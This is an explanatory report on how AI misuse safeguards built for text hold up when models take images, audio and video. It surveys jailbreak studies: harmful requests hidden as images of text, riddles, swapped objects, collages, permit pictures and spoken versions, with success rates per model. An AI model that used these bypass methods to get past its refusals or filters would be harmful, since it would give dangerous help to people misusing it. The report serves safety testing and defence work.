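# Text-trained misuse safeguards when AI models gain images, audio and video

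## How text misuse safeguards work and what images, audio and video change

A misuse safeguard is any measure meant to stop people from using an AI model to cause harm, such as by asking for help with a weapon or a fraud. Developers built the first safeguards for large language models that took in and produced only text. They taught the models to decline harmful written requests and trained filters on written prompts and replies. Many models now also handle images, audio or video. Each form in which content enters or leaves a model, including text, is called a modality. A multimodal model takes in or produces more than one modality directly, without first converting everything to text. Harmful content can therefore enter or leave the model in a form that the text safeguards never covered.

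### The layers a request meets

Developers combine several safeguards because each one sometimes fails. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described its safeguards in 2026 as refusals trained into the model, classifiers around the model, and detection and disruption of threats after the fact. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a similar arrangement. It starts with a written usage policy, because people have to define misuse before software can look for it.

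A request is first checked by an input classifier, a separate model that labels content as allowed or not and can block it. A classifier that reads only text is called a text filter. Anthropic builds its classifiers from its own Claude models and can run several at once, each detecting one kind of harm. When a classifier flags a request, Anthropic can add instructions, unseen by the user, that steer the reply away from harm. It stops the reply entirely only in a narrow set of cases.

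Any input that passes the input check reaches the main model, where the next safeguard is refusal training. Developers show the model harmful requests and reward it for declining them, and also show it harmless requests that it should answer. The resulting behavior is part of the model itself, so it works even with every classifier switched off, but it is only as broad as the training examples. People who want a harmful answer look for a jailbreak, an input designed to make a model do what its safeguards should prevent.

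The output check comes next, and it applies a classifier to the reply. An earlier Anthropic system judged the reply on its own, and attackers learned to obtain replies that looked innocent without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced it with an "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt and keeps assessing the reply against it as the model writes. Human testers found about half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt, though the checking took roughly 50 percent more compute. The same team later reduced the compute needed by having a smaller classifier screen all traffic and pass only the suspicious part, about a tenth, to a better one.

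OpenAI uses a similar two-step design for biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a published report on the model's safety tests and safeguards. A fast classifier first picks out conversations on those subjects. A slower model then classifies each reply by the type of threat it poses, if any, and blocks high-risk replies. For some uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity. When that activity suggests the model is about to produce harmful content, the system pauses the text before it reaches the user and runs a second check.

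The last layer applies to accounts. OpenAI can send accounts that cross a risk threshold to deeper automated review and, in some cases, to a person. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries, which can expose a campaign whose individual messages all look harmless. Both companies can ban users.

### Measuring a safeguard

Suppose a tester sends a system 1,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. The input check flags 80 of the harmful requests and 18 of the 900 harmless ones.

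- Recall, the share of harmful items that the classifier catches, is 80 percent.
- The false-positive rate, the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, is 18 in 900, or 2 percent.
- Precision, the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful, is 80 in 98, or about 82 percent.

Suppose 20 of 100 harmful test requests get through to the main model, which refuses 15 and answers 5. The attack success rate for the whole system, meaning the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer, is then 5 percent.

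That last figure depends heavily on which safeguards the tester switched on. OpenAI runs the jailbreak tests in its system card on the model alone, without the classifiers used in the product, so the scores measure only one layer of protection. The number of attempts also matters. In OpenAI's tests with persistent attackers, the model passes only if it resists every attempt, so a model that usually resists can still do badly when the attacker gets many attempts.

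Precision, for its part, depends on how rare misuse is. Put the same classifier in front of a million real messages of which only one in a thousand is harmful. It catches 800 of the 1,000 harmful messages and wrongly flags 19,980 of the others, so its precision drops below 4 percent and almost 20,000 messages run into a block for no reason. This is why developers push false positives to levels that look absurdly low on paper. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's earlier system refused 0.38 percent of production traffic, enough to limit its practical use, and that the new one flagged 0.05 percent. Per million exchanges, that is 3,800 against 500. (These are shares of all traffic, harmful exchanges included, so the true false-positive rate can hardly be higher.)

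Safeguards that catch more harmful requests also tend to block more harmless ones. SecureBio, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-6 Astra on biology requests with its safeguards on. The system refused 82.9 percent of the requests that SecureBio wanted refused, up from 66.2 percent for the previous model. It also refused 4.7 percent of the harmless requests, up from 1 percent.

### Chained systems and native multimodal systems

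Text filters need text, which voice products long produced as an intermediate step. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) describes ChatGPT's original Voice Mode as a chain of three models. The first transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote a reply, and the third read the reply aloud. Text filters placed before and after the language model in such a chain cover everything that either side says, apart from transcription errors. The design is still in use. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for developers, recommends it to those who want to inspect the intermediate text, run policy checks before the language model responds, and generate speech only from an approved answer.

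As a product, the chain was slow, with an average delay of 5.4 seconds when it used GPT-4, and it passed only the words to the language model, losing tone of voice, background noise and the fact that several people were talking. That loss had some safety benefit, because a language model that never receives a voice cannot be influenced by how it sounds or imitate it.

GPT-4o, which OpenAI announced in May 2024, replaced the chain of separate models with a single network for text, images and sound, and answered speech in about a third of a second on average. It can take in speech and reply in speech without producing any text for a filter to read, so anyone who wants a transcript has to make one separately. OpenAI did so, and added a separate check on the voice itself because a transcript can't capture everything. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) notes that it leaves out sound effects or an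 unexpected voice, for example.

In newer voice systems, even the transcript can change while a safeguard is using it. GPT-Live, from 2026, is "full-duplex", meaning it listens and speaks at the same time, so its conversations don't divide cleanly into turns. Parts of OpenAI's safety infrastructure still expect turns, and *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) describes a server that reconstructs them from partial transcripts and timing. The newest message stays provisional, and its wording and even its speaker can change as more sound arrives. A filter that acts immediately therefore relies on a provisional transcript, but if it waits, the user may already have heard the reply. The product still involves some text, because GPT-Live hands harder questions to OpenAI's other models. Those models' own safeguards cover the delegated work, according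 to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026).

Developers can also extract text from images. When OpenAI gave GPT-4 image input in 2023, it used software to extract written words from uploaded images and scored those words with its text classifier (*GPT-4V(ision) System Card*, 2023). This helps with a screenshot of a harmful request, but not with a photograph of an object, which contains no words to extract.

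If the 100 harmful requests from the earlier example arrive as pictures that the text filter cannot read, all 100 reach the main model. Even if the model still refuses three in four, which there are reasons to doubt, 25 get a harmful answer instead of 5.

### How a picture or a sound becomes vectors

To prepare text for a language model, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. A vector works like a position on a map with thousands of dimensions, and training moves tokens with related uses close together. Everything the model does next, including refusing a request, is done by calculating with these vectors.

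Images must be converted into vectors in the same space the language model uses for text. In the usual design, described in Interconnects' *OpenAI chases Her*, the system groups pixels into patches, which become tokens placed among the word pieces. An encoder, a separate network that turns raw input into vectors, does the conversion. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) notes that developers have often trained the encoder beforehand on a single kind of data, such as images alone. A connecting layer then translates the encoder's vectors into ones the language model can use. Audio goes through a similar process. According to Willison, audio counted as 25 tokens per second in Google's Gemini models in late 2024, so a minute of sound came to 1,500 tokens whether or not it contained speech. Video adds a sequence of images, often with a soundtrack.

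Refusal training on text teaches the model to refuse when an input falls in certain regions of its internal representation space. The connecting layer is trained to place images in that space so that the model can describe them and answer questions about them. This training doesn't ensure that a dangerous image will fall in a region where the model has learned to refuse.

Experiments on open models suggest that this is roughly what goes wrong. *MMAligner* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used text to locate the boundary of the refusal area in four models, and found that most harmful requests that included a picture fell outside it. The boundary still worked, because when the researchers artificially pushed the internal representation of a harmless picture request across it, the model refused that request too. *Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) found a matching pattern in the image tokens,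 which lay further from the vectors of risk-related words when an attack succeeded than when the model refused.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, searched ten models for individual neurons, the single values that a network computes, that drive refusal. They set each candidate neuron to its average value on harmless requests and checked whether the model became more likely to comply. For text they found about 88 such neurons per model, less than 0.01 percent of the total, and disabling them together cut refusals by 9 to 33 percentage points. For pictures they found at most nine in any model, and disabling those had no consistent effect. The pattern also held in the four models that had vision built in from the start instead of added to a finished language model, so native multimodal training does not by itself remove this difference between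 text and pictures.

The two accounts differ on how fundamental the fault is. Zhang and colleagues describe a working refusal mechanism that pictures fail to trigger, which seems repairable with a modest correction. Li and colleagues found no compact mechanism for visual harm. The difference probably comes partly from the test material. Zhang and colleagues used requests whose harmful meaning could be recovered from the picture and words together, while Li and colleagues searched for visual neurons by pairing every picture with the same neutral question, so that only the picture conveyed harm. The second case is harder, and text training helps least with it. Failure isn't certain, since OpenAI found that GPT-4o's refusals carried over well from text to speech. Developers have to measure each model's cross-modal gap, which is the difference in its safety behaviour when the same harmful request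 arrives as text and in another modality.

### Harm coming in and harm going out

Each new modality can open a way in, a way out, or both. OpenAI's main steps show how the two have alternated.

| Year | Step | New way in | New way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Image input (GPT-4 with vision) | Images | None; replies stay text |
| 2024 | Native speech (GPT-4o) | Audio | Audio |
| 2025 | Native image generation (GPT-4o) | None | Images |
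| 2026 | Full-duplex voice (GPT-Live) | Continuous audio | Continuous audio |

When a model accepts images, audio or video but still replies in text, some of the older safeguards remain useful. A text filter can still catch dangerous instructions in the reply, however the user asked for them. Inputs are harder to screen, especially when a harmless sentence and a harmless picture combine to make a harmful request, a case OpenAI singled out in 2023. A text filter and an image classifier could each work perfectly and still let that request through. An exchange classifier that reads only text also becomes less effective, because it misses the picture that would explain the reply.

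Some image checks use an older idea and don't depend on understanding the picture. Anthropic compares digital fingerprints of uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material. This detects files already on record but not new ones. To detect new material, a developer needs a multimodal classifier, which takes images, audio or video directly as input. OpenAI said in October 2025 that its classifiers assess text, image and audio content in real time.

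Adding a new type of output creates a different problem, because the request may be ordinary text and the harm may appear only in the output. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in 2026, OpenAI checks all the text and images that go into the generator, then checks the final picture before the user sees it. A spoken reply that starts within a third of a second mostly can't be checked in full before the user hears it, so the check has to run during the speech and cut it off if it finds a problem. Checking the words may also miss the harm, because a cloned voice can do damage with an innocent sentence.

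Media generation also weakens an argument for layered safeguards in text. In biology, OpenAI worries less about a single reply getting past one layer because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help over many steps, which gives the other layers and the account review time to act. But a single fabricated intimate image of a real person is enough to cause harm.

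## Testing whether refusals carry over to images

A published attack success rate for pictures usually isn't enough to measure a model's cross-modal gap. A model that answers 40 percent of the harmful pictures in a collection may also answer 40 percent of the same requests in writing, in which case its safeguards are weak but there is no gap between pictures and text.

### A paired test

To measure the gap between refusals of text and image requests, a tester needs a text version and an image version of each request, with the same meaning. If the request is already in words, the image version can be a picture of those words. If a photograph supplies part of the meaning, the text version can describe what the photograph shows. It also helps to send the text version with an unrelated, harmless picture, in case the presence of an image alone changes the model's behavior.

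Tests should allow the same number of attempts for the image and text versions of a request. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) sent encoded harmful requests to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 in both forms. The image versions succeeded on 15.1 percent of requests with one attempt and 40.9 percent with five, while the text versions succeeded on 4.4 percent and 10.7 percent. Comparing five image attempts with one text attempt would give a ninefold gap, but the gap is less than fourfold when the number of attempts is equal.

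Both forms also need the same judge, usually another model that classifies replies as harmful or not, and automatic judges make many mistakes. In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) had three people label replies from three open models and compared the labels with two common automatic methods. One method searches for stock refusal phrases and counts everything else as a successful attack, including gibberish. It caught 72 percent of the unsafe replies, and 69 percent of the replies it flagged were unsafe. The other method, Meta's classifier Llama Guard 4, caught only 51 percent of the unsafe replies, though 90 percent of those it flagged were unsafe. On models that had just been through safety training, it missed 74 percent of the unsafe replies. The human labelers also found 12 replies that contained a refusal and then leaked part of the answer, which neither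 method detects.

Misunderstandings need a separate count, because a model that can't read a picture looks safe. Suppose a tester sends a model 100 requests as text and 100 as pictures. The model answers 10 of the texts, refuses 89 and misunderstands 1. It answers 10 of the pictures, refuses 30 and misreads 60. The attack success rate is 10 percent for both, but among the requests the model understood, it answered about 10 percent of the texts and 25 percent of the pictures. If the next version reads pictures better, it may answer far more of them even with the same safety training.

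The corrected rate can also mislead, because the pictures a model can read may be the simpler ones, and simpler requests may be easier or harder to refuse. Reporting both the corrected and uncorrected rates is safest.

### FigStep in 2023 and in 2026

The best-known image test, FigStep, began as an attack. It puts the harmful request in an image of text and pairs it with a harmless typed instruction. In *FigStep*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) assembled 500 harmful questions on ten topics and tried the attack on six open models, where it succeeded 82.5 percent of the time on average. The paper was published at the AAAI conference in 2025 with the same figure, so the result describes an older generation of models than the publication date suggests.

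Those models relied almost entirely on refusals learned from text. In three of the six, all versions of MiniGPT-4, the developers had trained only the layer that connects the image encoder to the language model, so any refusals came from the underlying text model. FigStep rewords the question as well as turning it into a picture, so the 82.5 percent figure combines the effects of the picture and the wording.

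Retests in 2026 gave results from 0 to 73 percent. With five attempts per request, Azulay and colleagues measured 45.9 percent on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 3.8 percent on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (Chen, Dawoud and colleagues, 2026) used different requests, with one attempt each. It reported 0 percent on GPT-4o, 1 percent on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 73 percent on GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, an open model that reasons before it replies.

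A model's size and developer predict these results poorly. Of two Qwen3-VL models from Alibaba, FigStep succeeded against the one with 235 billion parameters in 49.1 percent of cases and against the one with 32 billion in 11.3 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 come from the same company and generation, but their results differed widely, though on different requests.

A low FigStep score is also weak evidence that a model will resist other image attacks. FigStep never succeeded against GPT-4o in tests by Chen and colleagues, but the model answered 81 percent of the same requests when a different published attack disguised the writing in the picture. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted that attack almost completely, but a third attack, which spreads the request over a collage, succeeded in 32 percent of cases. Researchers mostly publish attacks that work on at least one model, so the literature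 can make pictures look more dangerous than they are for a typical model. That literature is large, with image or video inputs in 58 of the 65 works whose empirical details Jain and colleagues tabulated.

### The same disguise in text and in pictures

Azulay and colleagues come closer to a paired test than most attack papers do. They took harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection, and hid their meaning in four visual ways: encoding the whole request, replacing a harmful object in a scene with a harmless one, replacing a harmful word printed on something in the picture with a harmless one, and turning the harmful concepts into riddles. Each method had a text counterpart, although the two replacement methods shared one.

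Three language models judged every reply as a refusal, a misunderstanding, partial compliance or full compliance. The majority verdict stood, and when there was no majority the reply got the lowest score. Two of the judges were also among the six models tested, which isn't ideal. But all three judges agreed in 84.3 percent of 3,975 runs, and they disagreed on the most important distinction, between refusal and compliance, in only 24 runs.

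The table gives attack success rates in percent, with five attempts per request. A riddle attack counted as successful if any combination of the prepared riddles worked.

| Model | Encoded, text | Encoded, image | Riddle, text | Riddle, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7 | 40.9 | 39.6 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 8.2 | 24.5 | 13.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1 | 14.5 | not reported | 6.3 |
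| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3 | 97.5 | 67.9 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8 | 86.2 | 51.6 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.9 | 87.4 | 62.3 | 38.4 |

For encoded requests, only Claude Haiku 4.5 has a large gap. The percentages imply a set of about 160 requests, so the difference is roughly four requests for GPT-5.2 and one request in the other direction for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3 Flash and the two Qwen models answered most encoded requests in either form, so they had very few refusals that could carry over to images.

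The gap on Claude Haiku 4.5 also varies by subject. Encoding cybercrime requests as images raised the success rate from 6.1 to 72.7 percent, while the rate for misinformation was 33.3 percent for both text and images. An average over all subjects would hide where the model most needs work.

Misunderstandings make this gap look smaller than it is. Claude Haiku 4.5 misunderstood 37.2 percent of the encoded images and 0.6 percent of the encoded texts. It complied fully with 13.5 percent of all the images and 3.9 percent of all the texts, or about 21 percent and 4 percent of those it understood.

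Riddles succeeded more often as text than as images on all five models with figures for both. Azulay and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity of visual riddles, and their counts of misunderstandings mostly support this explanation. Qwen3-VL-235B misunderstood 70.4 percent of the visual riddles and 38.1 percent of the written ones. Among those it understood, it complied with 56 percent of the visual riddles and 55 percent of the written ones, so this model's apparent safety with images comes entirely from misreading them. On Claude Haiku 4.5, counting only the riddles it understood narrows the gap but doesn't close it, with compliance at 17 percent for images and 35 percent for text.

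Replacing objects or words gives another ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which showed no gap on encoded requests, answered 19.0 percent of the written replacements, 45.6 percent of the pictures with a replaced object and 48.6 percent of the pictures with a replaced word. Gemini 3 Flash answered more of the written replacements (58.8 percent) than of the pictures with a replaced object (52.0 percent) or a replaced word (32.8 percent). A tester who tried only encoded requests would have missed Gemini 3.1 Pro's weakness on pictures with replacements.

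Azulay and colleagues conclude that text-based safety training does not automatically generalize to harmful intent in images. Their results support this, since two models from leading developers mostly refused harmful requests in text but failed to refuse them in pictures. But the size of the gap, and even its direction, depends on the model and the kind of request, so the results don't support the stronger claim, common in this literature, that pictures are generally an easier way than text to get past a model's refusals. Every harmful reply was still text, and a small text classifier that checked replies flagged most of the successful attacks that used encoded images.

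### Separating the picture from the wording

An attack usually changes several things at once, and three studies from 2026 tried to separate their effects. The largest, *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), combined 272 harmful aims with six ways of wording a request, such as fiction or academic analysis, and five kinds of accompanying picture. It presented each combination both as typed text and as writing inside an image. Sixteen models each answered the resulting 16,320 test items, producing 261,120 replies. GPT-5 scored each reply for harmfulness from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as a successful attack, and its scores agreed closely with those of human experts.

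Turning typed requests into images of text made these models somewhat safer on average. Typed requests succeeded 50.7 percent of the time, and the same requests as images succeeded 40.6 percent of the time. Misreading explains only a little of the difference. The models misunderstood 4.1 percent of the image requests and 0.4 percent of the typed ones. Without those cases, the success rates are 42.3 percent for images and 50.9 percent for typed requests.

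The gap between text and image success rates varied widely by model. It was 50.5 points on LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 and 34.3 points on Gemini 3 Flash, but only 0.8 points on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Wang and colleagues don't report which form succeeded more often on each model. The per-model gaps average 13.3 points, while the net difference across all models is 10.1, so the image form must have succeeded more often on some models.

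This comparison is limited because all six wordings resemble known jailbreaks and already worked half the time when typed. If the typed wording already gets past a refusal, a picture can't show any further effect. A test that started from plain requests, which most models refuse in text, would leave more room for a picture to weaken refusals.

Wording mattered far more than whether a request was delivered as text or as an image. The success rates of the most and least successful wordings differed by over 40 points on average. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one wording succeeded less than 1 percent of the time and another 91 percent, while switching between text and image changed the success rate by 0.8 points. A paired test therefore has to keep the words fixed, because a tester who rewrites a request to suit the picture may end up measuring the effect of the new wording.

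The accompanying pictures also raised the success rate, by an amount that depended on their content. The rate was 34.8 percent with no picture. A blank image added 2.2 points, and visual noise or a nature scene added less than 1 point. A picture related to the task added between 8 and 13 points, with an authorization document adding the most, followed by an identity credential. A picture of a permit seems to have made the models more likely to help by serving as a justification. A written claim to hold a permit might work just as well, so a proper paired test would include one as the text version.

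Chen and colleagues also found that the mere presence of an image has little effect. They tested 313 requests from StrongREJECT, another public collection, and kept the harmful instruction identical across conditions. GPT-4o answered 1.3 percent of the requests when they were sent as text alone, none when they were sent with a harmless, unrelated image, and 28.4 percent when they were sent with an attack collage.

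The researchers then tried to identify which property of the image was responsible, but mostly could not. Published explanations for successful attacks include visual complexity, the amount of fine detail, and how closely the picture relates to the request. When the researchers varied the number of distinct regions in the collage and held the rest constant, they detected no effect. Only one result could be attributed to a single measured property. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the success rate fell by about 12 percentage points when they reshuffled the generated scenes so that each request was paired with a scene made for another. The other four models in the main test showed no significant effect.

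The 12-point effect should be treated with some caution because it isn't much larger than the disagreement between automatic judges, which was roughly 10 points on this kind of material. A change in padding and borders, which the researchers had not meant to study, also went with a 19-point difference on the small open model Gemma-3-4B. Anyone comparing two versions of a model should therefore reuse the image files from the first test rather than generate new ones from the same requests.

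What a model did earlier in a conversation can also affect whether it refuses. Some systems can now call image tools while they reason, for example to mark up a picture and look at it again. Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety*, gave models a harmless visual puzzle that required such a tool, followed by a harmful question with a picture. They used 202 questions from MM-SafetyBench, a collection of harmful image and text pairs. On Qwen3-VL-235B, the attack success rate fell from 36.1 percent without the puzzle to 23.8 percent after it. The rate fell for all seven models in their main comparison, by an average of around 30 percent of the original rate.

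The researchers ruled out two simple explanations for the lower attack success rate after a tool call. An earlier text-only turn left the rate about the same, at 36 to 38 percent. Replacing the tool's returned image with a harmless one, an unsafe-looking one or plain noise also made little difference, with rates between 24.8 and 26.2 percent. Something about having called the tool seems to make the model more cautious, and internal measurements of Qwen3-VL-8B support this. Using this effect as a safeguard would be premature, because an attack success rate can't show whether the model also became more reluctant to answer harmless questions, and an attacker can often just start a new conversation. The model on its own and the product built around it can have different refusal rates, so both need to be tested.

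### Why a refusal might not carry over

One explanation is that refusal training generalizes less broadly than capability does. A model learns to read many kinds of picture from an enormous amount of material but sees far fewer examples of what to refuse, so it can understand some requests that it never learned to decline. Balaji and colleagues trace this idea, under the name "mismatched generalization", to 2023 research on text jailbreaks. It fits the uneven results well, including those of a model that refuses requests on one subject and complies on another. It is also hard for outsiders to disprove, because a missing training example could explain any failure and they rarely know what the examples were.

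Gong and colleagues proposed that an image can convey the meaning of a request to the language model without triggering a refusal. Zhang and colleagues and Li and colleagues later found much the same thing inside open models. This is probably the best explanation for the older open models, whose developers added an image encoder to a finished language model and did little safety training afterwards. Wang and colleagues' results conflict with it as a general explanation, because requests written in images succeeded less often on average than the same requests in typed text. If images usually bypassed the refusal mechanism, the requests in images should have succeeded more often.

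A third possibility is that the model works out the harmful meaning too late to refuse. Azulay and colleagues measured a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal in Qwen3-VL-32B. Harmful text produced it most strongly, openly harmful pictures moderately, and pictures that replaced the dangerous object with a harmless one hardly at all. In the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, however, words for the dangerous object stayed prominent in the later layers, where the model settles what the picture is about. The model may therefore infer the real object from its surroundings only after a refusal would normally form. The researchers call this analysis preliminary.

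The same measurement does not easily explain a gap between images and text, because written requests with a harmless stand-in also produced little of the refusal pattern. Late understanding would then weaken refusals of indirect requests in any form, and pictures would matter mainly because they offer many ways to be indirect. That would fit the riddle results, where written versions worked at least as well as drawn ones on most models.

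These explanations can each account for different failures, and they call for different repairs. If the refusal training lacks image examples, a developer can add them. If images don't reach the refusal mechanism, correcting their internal representation might be enough. If understanding comes late, the failure is harder to fix at the input, and a check on the finished reply is more valuable. Nobody can yet tell the cause of a failure from an attack success rate. Chen and colleagues looked for a cause in how Qwen3-VL-8B distributes its attention over the image, and found no relation between that distribution and whether the attack succeeded.

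### How far text-only safety training reaches

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) argued in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* that even if refusals fail to carry over to images, repeating the safety training with pictures may be unnecessary. They reasoned that every input ends up in the language model, so a model that has stopped producing harmful answers should stop for pictures too.

They tested this with unlearning, a kind of training that makes chosen outputs less likely. The training minimizes a sum of three terms:

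−0.5 × H + R + K

H is the model's error in reproducing a harmful answer, and the minus sign means training increases this error. R is its error in producing a refusal to the same request. K measures how far its replies to harmless requests have drifted from those of the original model, so keeping K small helps keep the model useful. The researchers trained on text alone, changed only the language model, and left the image encoder and the connecting layer unchanged.

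Text-only training worked surprisingly well on two versions of LLaVA, an open model. On one set of image attacks, the share of replies that Llama Guard flagged as unsafe fell from 75.7 to 7.5 percent for LLaVA-1.5 and from 54.9 to 2.1 percent for LLaVA-1.6. Accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures hardly changed. Training took a little over two hours, compared with about 14 hours for the versions that used images.

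Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments don't fully support their conclusion that unlearning with images offers no added benefit. Their image version of unlearning used only FigStep pictures, all of one style, and left 28.5 percent of LLaVA-1.5's replies to the same attacks unsafe. With ordinary refusal training on a much more varied set of image attacks, the figure was 7.9 percent, practically level with text-only unlearning. They never tried unlearning on that varied set, so the fairest comparison is missing. Their results better support their other conclusion, that the range of harms in the data matters more than whether the data contains images, because a broad text collection beat a narrow image collection.

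Two years later Balaji and colleagues repeated the text-only training on LLaVA-1.5 and two other older open models, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS. The result held up on FigStep pictures, with attack success dropping below 5 percent on all three models. The researchers then made 90 new pictures of written requests in 11 styles, on subjects that the training had covered. Depending on the model, Llama Guard flagged 16 to 39 percent of the replies as unsafe, and 58 to 69 percent of the replies contained no refusal phrase.

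Balaji and colleagues take the higher range as the share of harmful behavior that came back. That claim is too strong, since a reply without a refusal phrase may be nonsense. The lower range is probably too low, given how many unsafe replies Llama Guard missed after this kind of training. The true share is likely somewhere in between, which is still much worse than the FigStep score had suggested. The results of their improved method, which trains only the most influential parts of the model, are uncertain for the same reason. With this method, Llama Guard flagged no replies, but 47 percent of LLaVA-1.5's replies still contained no refusal phrase.

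They also tried the reverse, training on harmful pictures and testing with text, but this carried over less reliably. Llama Guard flagged 13.9 percent of LLaVA-1.5's replies to written requests, 9.7 percent of IDEFICS's and 2.8 percent of InstructBLIP's. The differences may come from how each model connects images to language. InstructBLIP compresses every picture into 32 vectors before passing it to the language model, while LLaVA-1.5 places a long series of image vectors next to the text. Training only the image encoder or only the connecting part did not make the model safer on text.

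This makes broad text training a good, inexpensive start for developers, and gives them a reason to keep the text examples when they add pictures. Tests still need to include pictures. All the models in these two studies are small and old, and none had native multimodal training, so the results may not hold for current products. Even among three similar models, Balaji and colleagues knew of no way to predict how far the training would carry over without testing it. The tests that finally exposed the weakness used picture styles that were missing from the standard test.

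## Testing whether refusals carry over to speech and video

Researchers have tested refusals far less with speech and video than with images. Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues tabulated, nine involve audio and four specifically target video. The audio tests also use older models than the image tests, so they are a better guide to what a developer should measure than to how a current voice product will behave.

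### What speech and video add

A model that takes in speech directly receives the accent, tone, background noise and other voices that a transcript loses. Noise or an unfamiliar accent can make the model mishear a harmful word. An angry tone or a background sound can change what a sentence means without changing its transcript. When two people talk at once, the model has to work out whose request to answer.

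A tester needs a typed request, a clean recording of the same words, and altered recordings that each differ from the clean one in a single property of the sound. If the model refuses the typed request but answers the clean recording, the switch to speech caused the failure. If it refuses both and answers only an altered recording, the change to the sound caused it.

Video adds order and motion to still images. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a step-by-step tutorial on assembling a dangerous device, where the harm lies in the sequence and may not show in any single frame. The meaning can also be split across several clips, or between the video and the typed question. A tester can check whether video itself weakens refusals by also sending the same frames as still images.

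### The same request typed and spoken

In *JALMBench*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) took 246 harmful requests from four public collections, converted them to speech with Google's text-to-speech software, and sent both the typed and spoken versions to 12 models. Six of the models expected audio with every message, so their typed requests came with a second of silence. GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as a successful attack.

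The average success rate was 17.0 percent for typed requests and 21.5 percent for spoken ones, but the results for individual models look quite different.

| Model | Typed | Spoken | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni | 9.6 | 58.9 | +49.3 |
| VITA-1.0 | 12.6 | 41.5 | +28.9 |
| Freeze-Omni | 9.8 | 13.0 | +3.2 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.8 | 3.3 | +2.5 |
| DiVA | 5.3 | 7.7 | +2.4 |
| VITA-1.5 | 12.6 | 14.6 | +2.0 |
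| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.1 | 5.7 | +1.6 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 18.7 | 19.5 | +0.8 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 6.9 | 7.3 | +0.4 |
| SALMONN | 38.2 | 38.6 | +0.4 |
| SpeechGPT | 29.8 | 20.7 | −9.1 |
| Spirit LM | 56.1 | 27.2 | −28.9 |

Two models, LLaMA-Omni and VITA-1.0, account for the whole average gap. The other ten have an average success rate of 18.2 percent for typed requests and 15.8 percent for spoken ones. On eight of the 12 models, speech raised the success rate by between 0.4 and 3.2 points. For GPT-4o-Audio, one of the eight, successful requests rose from two to eight. A difference that small could be chance on any one model, but all eight moved in the same direction, so there is probably a small real effect. A small effect also fits OpenAI's finding that GPT-4o's refusals mostly carried over to speech.

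Peng and colleagues attribute the low spoken rates of SpeechGPT and Spirit LM to poor performance with audio, so the rates are not a sign of safety. They measured speech understanding with a separate quiz rather than checking whether the models understood each request, so misheard requests may be hiding part of the gap on other models too.

LLaMA-Omni's failure also shows in its internal representations, which separate harmful from harmless requests when they are typed but group them in a single cluster when they are spoken. Qwen2-Audio uses a similar audio encoder but still separates harmful from harmless spoken requests. VITA-1.5 has almost none of the gap between typed and spoken requests that VITA-1.0 had, so a developer can evidently close it between versions.

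Peng and colleagues recommend a different design, in which software converts sound into discrete tokens, much like word pieces, and the model trains on a mix of speech and text. Their main evidence is that GLM-4-Voice, which works this way, had nearly equal typed and spoken rates. But their comparison of voices gives a spoken rate of 26.4 percent, not 19.5, for the same model and recordings, which would make its gap much larger than Qwen2-Audio's. The other two models that use audio tokens, SpeechGPT and Spirit LM, handle speech too poorly to support the argument.

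Speaking a text jailbreak aloud can make it more or less effective. In JALMBench, persuasive rewording succeeded about equally often typed (86.3 percent) and spoken (90.4 percent). Wrapping the request in layers of fiction succeeded 36.8 percent of the time when typed but 21.8 percent when spoken, while preceding it with examples of harmful answers rose from 15.6 percent typed to 42.3 percent spoken.

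*Audio Jailbreak* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced AJailBench, a set of 1,495 written jailbreaks that software read aloud in 118 voices. The researchers tested seven models and, for four of them, also sent the typed version to the underlying text model. A GPT-4o-based judge found policy violations in 35.0 percent of GPT-4o's replies to speech and 49.6 percent of its replies to text. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-Audio also violated policy slightly less often with speech. Only LLaMA-Omni did so more often with speech (74.7 percent) than with text (65.8 percent). The comparison is somewhat biased against text, because the researchers had kept only jailbreaks that already worked on ChatGPT in writing.

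### Voices, accents and languages

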